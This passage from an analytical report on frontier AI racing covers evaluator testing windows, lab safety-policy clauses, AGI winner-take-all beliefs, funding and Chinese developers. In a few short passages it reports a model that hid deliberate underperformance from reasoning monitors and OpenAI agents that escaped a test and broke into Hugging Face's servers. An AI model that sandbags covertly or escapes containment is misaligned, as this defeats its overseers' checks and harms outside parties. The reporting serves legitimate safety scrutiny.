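METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models are the closest to a consistent series, and they don't show a steady decline in testing time. METR had about a week with o1-preview and GPT-4.5, around three weeks with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time.

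Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of this kind. Of the models since o1-preview, only GPT-5 clearly had that much time. METR got access to it exactly 20 business days before its release and spent three of those four weeks evaluating it.

How early the testers finish also matters. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before its release, which left OpenAI time to act on the results. METR finished testing o1-preview only three days before its release, so OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch if METR had found a serious problem.

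### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 is the usual basis for comparison. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the release. One tester later told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the testing, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). A week of testing would probably have missed them. But few later models could match the length of GPT-4's testing, because OpenAI had to invent many of its tests along the way. Microsoft also gave some of the public early access to the model by putting it into Bing five weeks before the official release.

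How long GPT-4o was tested for safety depends on which tests one counts. Outside experts had versions of it for about ten weeks before its release on May 13, 2024. But The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed the tests required by its new Preparedness Framework into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the next day. OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

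### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025, shortly before the release of o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, citing eight OpenAI staff and outside testers. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, they said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, and complained that they lacked resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester calling the change "reckless".

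METR had three weeks to test o3, which doesn't fit this description well. Other testers may have had much less time, or received a near-final version only in the last few days before release. Comparing o3 with GPT-4 also makes the cut in testing time look sudden, but METR had more than twice as long with o3 as it had with o1-preview seven months earlier.

The sources also criticized what OpenAI tested. An attacker might train a model further to make it better at, for example, designing biological weapons, so OpenAI had promised to test specially trained versions of its models. It had apparently done so only with older, weaker models. OpenAI also gave testers checkpoints, intermediate versions that it kept improving before release. A former employee called this bad practice.

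Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed to its use of automation and said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. That isn't true of every developer's checkpoints, since AISI found that the final version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was considerably more capable than the early version it had first tested.

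In 2025, it was reasonable to argue that automation let safety testing take less time. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI that summer to search GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and people would have needed much longer to read it all. But searching a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reveals what the model is doing. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide the fact, software that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

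Better safeguards also take longer to test. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past their safeguards. Testers who get a week with every model therefore test the best-protected ones less thoroughly.

### Late safety reports from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, a short form of system card, 22 days later. Google said that it had tested the model and that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry.

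xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. An adviser to the company said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had taken even longer with GPT-4o, whose system card came out 87 days after the model.

A late report means that people used the model for weeks before outsiders could check the developer's reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the testing was late or short. Reports published promptly can also have problems. OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release and revised it several times that month, once to replace health scores from a test it had set up wrongly.

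### Outside testers in late 2026

AISI tested Astra before its release in September 2026, but limited time restricted the depth of its analysis, and it couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent. It got no early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which came out the same week. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests.

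eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* found no clear explanation. Anthropic had recently paused some outside hacking tests after a security incident. It had also limited the earlier Mythos 5 to selected American organizations after a US government review, but AISI had still tested that model.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested that Anthropic's next launch would show whether skipping the tests was a single decision or a new policy. It was probably a single decision, since AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, according to its December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

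### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework four days after the Financial Times report. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It also promised that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

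Anthropic had added a similar clause to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, except in an extreme emergency. Under the revision, if a rival was about to build a dangerous model without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own contribution to the risk would be small. The revision also lengthened the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six.

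In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Time, Anthropic still promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

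These clauses come close to making racing company policy, because they let a developer take less care when its rivals do. None of them mentions funding, but investment could still trigger a clause by financing a careless newcomer, and one such newcomer might be enough. In Polborn's model, too, the most reckless competitor determines how much risk the others take.

### Releases that developers delayed or restricted

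Developers have also held models back. In July 2025, Altman postponed a publicly downloadable model to allow more safety tests, and OpenAI released it in August. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted partners only, according to R&D World. OpenAI continued testing the model's safeguards during this preview, which lasted about two weeks.

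OpenAI interrupted its work more seriously that summer. In July it revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In response, it paused some training of its latest models, according to Fortune (2026). On August 28, OpenAI restarted one large run but kept some smaller ones on hold. It had also delayed Astra because of the model's hacking ability, then released it in stages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

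OpenAI accepted these delays while Anthropic, Google and Meta were about to release new models, so rivalry doesn't always override caution. But OpenAI had just had a public accident, and it might not have accepted the delays for a danger that only its own testers could see.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

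The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They also worried that the company might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denied, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

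OpenAI didn't say publicly what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders couldn't judge which account was right. OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion at the time, but neither side mentioned this. Although the dispute isn't about how many days testers get, METR will learn less in the same number of days if employees become afraid to speak to it.

### Whether money was among the reasons for hurrying

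Staff and testers in these cases mostly blamed competition from rivals, and nobody blamed investors, lenders or a shortage of cash. Two weeks after OpenAI had arranged to raise $40 billion, they also complained of too few resources for testing o3. OpenAI could evidently have afforded more testing but chose to spend the money on other things.

Most of these explanations came from anonymous staff and testers, who had no obvious reason to hide it if OpenAI was hurrying for its investors' sake. The company itself would be unlikely to admit that. Investors' money may also have affected OpenAI indirectly by funding its rivals, since one of the three that The Decoder names, xAI, depended on outside investors.

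Judging by the release dates, short testing may be linked to fundraising. Five models in the table had a week or less with one of the listed testers. Four of these (o1-preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and Opus 4.6) were released in the five weeks before their developer announced a large funding round. Apparently none of the models with longer testing were. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to about three weeks for the two it tested in the months after the company's $40 billion round.

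This evidence is thin because the testers differ and the two companies raised money so often that some overlap was likely. According to press reports at the time, investors had also settled most of the terms before these models came out, so rushing the launches would have gained the companies little. If fundraising did shorten the tests, the pressure came from needing money rather than having it, which would fit the idea that secure funding reduces racing.

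## The belief that the first to build AGI takes all

The OpenAI staff and testers who blamed rivals for short testing didn't explain why losing to a rival would be so bad. A common answer in the industry is that whoever builds AGI first will win nearly everything. The argument has four steps:

1. AGI will be able to improve itself, or to take over whole markets.
2. A small lead will therefore grow into a large one.
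3. Coming second will be worth little.
4. A developer should therefore buy as much speed as it can afford.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind". He was explaining why he doubted that the United States and China would agree on a safety treaty, but people make the same argument about companies. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes him and disputes his conclusion.

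### Whether a small lead would grow

AI that helps build better AI could make progress faster and faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a forecast that AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade. It also cites sceptics, who point out that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

If a follower does everything the leader did three months later, faster progress leaves the lag at three months but widens the gap in capability. When the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year, a three-month lag meant a gap of 1.5 points. At 14 points a year, the gap is 3.5 points. If AI made progress ten times faster than that, the gap would be 35 points, nearly as much as Anthropic gained on its own version of the index between February 2025 and November 2026.

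For the lead to grow in months as well, the leader has to do something the follower can't, such as running its better AI on far more chips. Copying shortens the lead. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that competitors could reproduce any published advance almost immediately. Secrecy would help the leader only if it could keep its secrets. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that frontier companies are far from ready to stop capable governments from stealing their work.

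Leads have been short since 2023. Sixteen labs overtook the original GPT-4 within 20 months of its release, and xAI went from nothing to third place in 17 months. This is good evidence that a lead in chatbots doesn't last, but weaker evidence that a lead in AGI wouldn't, because AI was doing little of the research at the time. By Anthropic's figures, Claude began to lead a substantial share of the company's research only in 2026. A lead can also be larger than public releases show, since Anthropic keeps stronger models for internal use.

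### Whether second place is worth little

In business, second place has been worth a great deal. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year and OpenAI's at $50 billion. Customers who switch models every few weeks make it hard for any leader to shut out the others. (The two companies' similar valuations prove less. Investors would also value them about equally if each had the same chance of winning a single enormous prize.)

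The argument looks stronger if AGI brings military power. But in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive. A country with AGI could not test a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence under real conditions, and its opponent could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. A nuclear power that lost the race would therefore still be dangerous to attack.

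Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if they are wrong. Likewise, a company executive who mistakenly thinks second place is worthless will hurry just as much as one who is right.

### Whether any affordable speed is worth buying

Even a developer that expects the winner to take everything might do better to hold back, because the winner could lose control of its AI. The philosophy teacher's post models this with two competitors who each choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If only one does, it gains W, unless it loses control, which happens with probability q and costs both competitors D. A competitor whose rival is holding back should also hold back if:

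q > W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer should prefer a mutual halt to building alone once the chance of catastrophe reaches 10%. That threshold rises to 50% if a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. By that estimate, he should prefer a mutual halt if he thinks a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

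The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, because that matters only if the rival builds anyway. If the rival does build, a competitor faces the risk of catastrophe whether or not it builds too, so it should build and at least have a chance of winning. Each side will therefore hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

The model treats both competitors' AI as equally dangerous, but most developers seem to consider themselves more careful than their rivals, which gives them an extra reason to build. Another problem, raised by a reader of the post, is that people who run AI companies might expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age, which would make W much larger for them than for most people.

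So the last step of the argument doesn't follow from the other three. Someone who accepts that the first to build AGI takes all still has to decide how dangerous AGI is and whether anyone else would stop.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote about DeepMind

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the founders' emails from 2015 to 2018, when AI labs had far less money. OpenAI (2024) published others in its defence. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

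The emails show that OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google before they had the money to do it. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's London lab, the year before. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that a reader compiled for an online forum.

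The founders also competed for staff. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on the team. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers.

But OpenAI couldn't afford to compete with Google on computing power. Musk had insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. As a non-profit, OpenAI actually got under $45 million from Musk and just over twice that from its other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). In July 2017, Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote that OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used for training, and estimated that Google Brain, another Google lab, had about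 100,000. He wanted 5,000, and thought AGI might ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

The founders then turned money down. Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control of a new for-profit company. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told him in a September 2017 email that this could let him become a dictator if the company built AGI. They all feared the same of Hassabis. Musk stopped funding them until they committed to staying. This is some of the best evidence that the founders believed what they said about AGI, because they lost their largest donor by acting on it. It isn't proof, since they also had ordinary reasons to want control of their own company. They admitted in the same email that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions.

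In December 2018, Musk said OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant next to Google without a dramatic change, and that it needed billions of dollars a year. Three months later, OpenAI created a company that could raise money from investors and pay the first ones up to 100 times their investment.

Both sides in the lawsuit chose documents that helped their case, so the emails don't give a complete picture. But the two sides agree on why OpenAI needed investors. In his court filing, quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, Musk also says the founders began to worry in 2017 that donations wouldn't be enough. At the trial, Altman argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

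The belief therefore led to a new competitor and a bidding war for researchers, but it didn't bring in enough money for the computing power the founders thought they needed.

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter, from April 2018, argued that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI because safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

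Someone who thought second place was worthless would not make this promise. The founders seem to have feared that the wrong people would win, which is different from wanting the prize themselves. That fear can still keep a race going indefinitely, because each developer decides for itself whether a rival is trustworthy. Brundage observes that AI companies are often suspicious of each other, and that some see themselves as a safer or more transparent version of another.

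The suspicion of Hassabis also continued after OpenAI was no longer short of money. In 2023 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, wrote to Microsoft's Satya Nadella that OpenAI must not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

### What executives said about spending too much

The next table gives statements by six executives on whether spending too little on AI is worse than spending too much. The statements come from emails, posts, interviews and an earnings call.

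| Date | Executive | Statement | Main source of the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | Musk, xAI | competing in AI costs at least several billion dollars a year | investors |
| May 2024 | Altman, OpenAI | it doesn't matter whether OpenAI burns $500 million or $50 billion a year if it can pay its bills | investors |
| July 2024 | Sundar Pichai, Google | the risk of underinvesting is "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting | profits |
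| September 2025 | Zuckerberg, Meta | misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars is a smaller risk than building too slowly | profits |
| November 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | having too little computing power is more likely, and more serious, than having too much | investors |
| December 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | some competitors are taking too much risk with their spending | investors |
| January 2026 | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | parts of AI investment look like a bubble | profits |

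Pichai's reasoning doesn't depend on AGI. He pointed out that if Google built too much infrastructure, it could use it for other things. A company can reasonably overbuild if spare capacity costs it little and a shortage costs it a lot. In the formula inventory planners use, if a missing unit costs u and an idle one costs o, the best capacity is the amount that covers demand with probability u/(u+o). If a missing unit costs four times as much as an idle one, the company should build enough to meet demand in 80% of cases.

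Amodei's planning suggests the opposite. Anthropic bases its capacity on roughly the 10th percentile of the growth it expects, which makes sense under this formula only if idle capacity is nine times as costly as a shortage. That is consistent with Anthropic's hurried purchase of $5 billion of extra computing in the third quarter of 2026, but a company willing to pay any price for speed probably wouldn't plan this way. Even a firm believer in AGI might, though, because bankruptcy would take the company out of the race.

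### Telling belief from sales talk

Executives who are raising money have an obvious reason to exaggerate the prize. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. Those people had some appetite for donating, he wrote, and a "very large appetite" for investing. Brockman may have believed the forecast himself, but it was already attracting money.

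Costly actions are better evidence of belief than statements. Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta, so a $200 billion mistake would cost him about $25 billion. He would probably not risk that just to impress investors, although he may be protecting Meta's advertising business rather than chasing AGI. Altman's statements are harder to judge this way. He told Musk in 2022 that he had no shares in OpenAI, so he had little to gain from a higher share price but also little to lose by overspending.

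How developers divide their computing power may be more revealing. A developer that expects the first to build AGI to take everything should be willing to turn customers away and give the chips to its researchers. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI spent about 74% of its computing budget on research and training in 2024, but used only about half of its computing power for them in 2025. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures dollars and the second measures computing. OpenAI moved towards serving customers while its leaders were describing AGI as close. Revenue can pay for later research, but the shift looks more like the choice of a company that needs sales than of one betting everything on building AGI first.

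### What the belief doesn't explain

The belief explains why Google and Meta race even though they don't need investors. Cheap outside capital can't be their direct reason, although it funds some of their rivals. The belief also explains why people founded OpenAI when it had little hope of matching Google's budget.

This belief doesn't by itself explain why releases sped up when they did, because it stayed the same. OpenAI's founders already thought in 2015 that it mattered enormously who built AGI first, but the typical gap between releases at OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 133 days in 2023 to about 60 in 2026.

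The belief may have become more urgent for the public and investors because AGI seemed nearer, but that explanation is less convincing for the founders, who already expected AGI soon in 2017. In an email that July, Sutskever suggested that computers might be fast enough for AGI in as little as four years and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four, which would have meant AGI between 2023 and 2025. He wrote this years before the founders could release a new model every two months. By 2023 they also had much more money, a technology that worked and millions of customers.

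### Rivalry for users and between states

Competition for customers could explain much of Google's hurry. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022 because ChatGPT threatened the search business, according to The New York Times. A company protecting its advertising business would respond to such a threat even if it expected AI to improve slowly and never reach AGI. The fact that self-funded companies are racing is therefore weaker evidence that they believe the first to build AGI takes all than it first seems.

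A company competing for users wants to release good products often and cheaply, while a company competing to build AGI first might prefer to keep its best model for its own researchers. Anthropic has done both, and its sales help pay for its research.

The founders were also thinking about rivalry with China. In July 2017, Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions to Brockman and Sutskever as a possible reason to change course. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project later. American politicians have since taken up the idea of a race. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project, although *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

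The United States has a reason to want its AI companies to move fast because of its rivalry with China, but that rivalry gives OpenAI little reason to beat Anthropic by a week. If China were the companies' main concern, it would be enough for either of them to win, and they could share safety research or even computing power without losing anything they cared about.

### Investors who share the belief

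Some investors, like SoftBank's Son, believe in AGI too. Their belief makes capital cheaper for developers, so the effects of belief and capital are hard to separate. Suppose a developer's ordinary business is worth $500 billion, and investors also see a 5% chance that it will win an AGI prize worth $10 trillion today. That chance adds $500 billion to the company's value. To raise $50 billion, the company now has to sell only 5% of its shares instead of 10%, even though interest rates and its sales haven't changed.

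Something like this probably happened before 2026. In early 2025, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. xAI's sales couldn't justify that price, so its investors must have expected very large growth or trusted Musk. On this view, the belief speeds up the race partly by making capital cheap, so it makes little sense to ask whether the belief or the capital is the real cause.

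A developer also can't act on the belief without capital. O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, reported for the Associated Press that Musk and Altman disagreed about nearly everything at their trial but agreed that building AI would take enormous amounts of money. In 2017, OpenAI held the belief but had only 600 GPUs. If speed requires both belief and capital, the percentage of credit each one gets depends on which is removed first, as in Gan's model.

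But investors' belief in AGI had less influence on prices by 2026. Anthropic's valuation rose roughly in line with its revenue, so investors seem to have been paying mainly for sales. OpenAI couldn't fill its autumn round even after lowering the price, although its leaders showed no sign of becoming less confident about AGI. Investors who thought OpenAI had a good chance of winning nearly everything would hardly have declined to invest at $1.25 trillion because they wanted a slightly lower valuation.

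## Chinese developers with less money and fewer chips

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, says he wants to build AGI, as OpenAI's founders did. But DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, and the other Chinese start-ups raised far less than OpenAI or Anthropic. If abundant capital makes developers race, these companies should have raced less, even if their founders believed in AGI just as strongly.

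### How large the gap in money was

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, tracks private investment in AI and counts each country's "notable" models. The 2025 figures below are as Quartz reported them, and the 2024 figure for American investment is from TheCCPress' *U.S. AI investment hits $109.1B in 2024 amid policy shifts*. The rest come from earlier editions of the index.

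| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US private AI investment ($ billion) | 67.2 | 109.1 | 285.9 |
| Chinese private AI investment ($ billion) | 7.8 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| US investment as a multiple of Chinese | 9 | 12 | 23 |
| Notable US models | 61 | 40 | 50 |
| Notable Chinese models | 15 | 15 | 30 |

In 2025, private AI investment in China was about 4% of America's, but China produced 60% as many notable models. American investment had quadrupled in two years, while the number of notable American models fell. The number of notable models doesn't closely follow private investment, but it is also a poor measure of racing, since it includes specialised models and depends on what the compilers consider notable.

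Private investment figures also understate how much money Chinese developers had. According to Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*, the index estimates that state funds have put about $184 billion into Chinese AI companies since 2000. Spread evenly, that is about $7 billion a year, and including it would reduce the American lead in 2025 from 23:1 to about 15:1. If the whole amount were spread evenly over the last ten years instead, the lead would still be about 9:1.

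Spending by large Chinese companies narrows the gap further. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. That is more than all the private AI investment the index recorded for China in 2025. Alibaba also invested about $800 million in Moonshot, the start-up that makes the Kimi models, for roughly a third of the company. Moonshot therefore had the backing of a rich cloud company, much as Anthropic had Amazon's.

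### What the export controls limited

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since 2022, and has changed the rules several times.

| Date | US decision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | blocks sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia makes the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | blocks the A800 and H800 too | Nvidia makes the H20, which has much less computing power |
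| December 2024 | restricts the fast memory that AI chips need | Chinese chipmakers find it harder to make substitutes |
| April 2025 | requires a licence for the H20 | sales stop until the government agrees in July to grant licences |
| January 2026 | considers H200 sales case by case | Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stay off limits |

These rules cover chips shipped to China, but Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. According to Dolphin Research's analysis for investors on Huxiu, Moonshot does about 70% of its frontier pretraining on Blackwell chips rented overseas and most of the rest on Nvidia chips in China. It uses Chinese chips mainly for later training. Moonshot is therefore short of chips partly because it lacks the money to rent more.

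### DeepSeek before it had investors

Liang started DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before the first export controls. Liang told the Chinese publication 暗涌 that venture investors wanted commercial results too quickly for a company doing basic research. In a second interview, in July 2024, he said money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was.

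DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. It got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, so the training took about eight weeks.

The figure covers only the final training of V3. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said, and also staff and the purchase of the chips. At $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. If final training made up 9.6% of the research computing for V3, as it did for OpenAI in 2024, all of that computing would have cost about $58 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, using chip counts that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed.

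V3's training run was still small by American standards. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model like V3 is six operations per token (a piece of text) for each active parameter (a number the model uses to process that token). V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4's training used about 150 times as many.

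On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 to reason step by step. DeepSeek later said this extra training cost $294,000. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, 46 days after o1's full release. R1's release set off a sharp fall in American technology shares.

DeepSeek didn't need speculative capital to compete, but it did have money. Liang had a profitable hedge fund and could ignore what investors wanted. In this respect, DeepSeek is closer to Google and Meta than to OpenAI.

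### How often Chinese developers released models

The next table uses the same counting rule as the earlier one for American releases. It covers six Chinese developers between December 2024 and February 2026, before most of the new money arrived. The dates come from company announcements. Zhipu uses the name Z.ai abroad.

| Developer | Releases counted | Median gap (days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | M1 (Jun 16, 2025), M2 (Oct 27), M2.1 (Dec 23), M2.5 (Feb 12, 2026) | 57 |
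| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 (Jul 28, 2025), GLM-4.6 (Sep 30), GLM-4.7 (Dec 22), GLM-5 (Feb 11, 2026) | 64 |
| Moonshot | K2 (Jul 11, 2025), K2 Thinking (Nov 6), K2.5 (Jan 27, 2026) | 100 |
| DeepSeek | V3 (Dec 26, 2024), R1 (Jan 20, 2025), V3.1 (Aug 21), V3.2 (Dec 1) | 102 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (Apr 29, 2025), Qwen3-Max (Sep 24), Qwen3.5 (Feb 16, 2026) | 147 |
| StepFun | Step-3 (Jul 25, 2025), Step 3.5 Flash (Feb 2, 2026) | 192 |

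Frequent releases evidently don't require plentiful venture capital. In 2025, MiniMax and Zhipu released models slightly more often than OpenAI and Anthropic, whose median gaps between releases were 84 and 75 days. Chinese start-ups of all kinds raised only $54 billion that year, according to KPMG, down from $146 billion in 2021.

The two fastest companies were also the two preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. Zhipu listed on January 8, 2026 and MiniMax the next day, and each released a new model 17 days before its listing. DeepSeek, which wasn't looking for investors, took longer between releases. This resembles the American pattern in which the shortest safety tests came just before large funding rounds, and it suggests that developers may hurry more when they need money than when they already have it. StepFun doesn't fit this pattern, since it released little in the months before it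 raised 5 billion yuan in January 2026.

### Following the American leaders

A developer that is behind can release models quickly without racing, because others have already found out what works. OpenAI had shown with o1 that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning, so DeepSeek didn't have to bet on an untested idea.

Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this accusation and was campaigning for tighter export controls.

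The best Chinese model trailed Anthropic's by only 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, according to the AI Index. Some people in the industry thought Moonshot's Kimi K3 cut the gap to about three months in the middle of the year, but by October they put it at six to twelve months. According to Huxiu, they blamed American developers' defences against distillation, such as hiding a model's reasoning. If they are right, Chinese developers depended on research that American investors had paid for. A funding crash in the United States could then slow Chinese releases too, which makes China less useful as a comparison group.

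### A price war with fewer survivors

Chinese developers also competed on price. In May 2024, DeepSeek offered its V2 model for 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens. Within weeks, Alibaba cut one of its prices by 97%, and the search company Baidu made two models free. Liang said that he hadn't meant to start a price war and that DeepSeek had set its prices a little above its costs.

Alibaba and Baidu could pay for the cuts out of profits, but many start-ups couldn't. Chinese investors had picked out six promising start-ups, nicknamed the "AI tigers": Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. By early 2025, 01.AI had stopped training the largest models and Baichuan was concentrating on medicine. Scarce capital may have taken these two out of the race without slowing the fastest of the other four. This is some of the better evidence that money affects how many developers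 compete.

Most of these companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model on their own computers. This helps rivals, so a developer would be unlikely to do it if it expected the first company to build AGI to take everything. But a company behind the leaders gives away less by publishing, and it gains users who might not otherwise trust a little-known Chinese company. Publishing may become harder, since China has drafted export rules that would cover models above 2 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

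Liang seems to care more about AGI than about customers. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang told investors DeepSeek would do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else. The desire to catch up and win customers explains the other companies' behaviour well enough. In October 2026, they faced a new threat at home and abroad because Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model offered better value than most similar Chinese models.

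### What changed when the money arrived in 2026

Chinese funding rose abruptly in 2026, which allows a comparison of the same companies before and after. KPMG gives these quarterly totals for all venture capital in China, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
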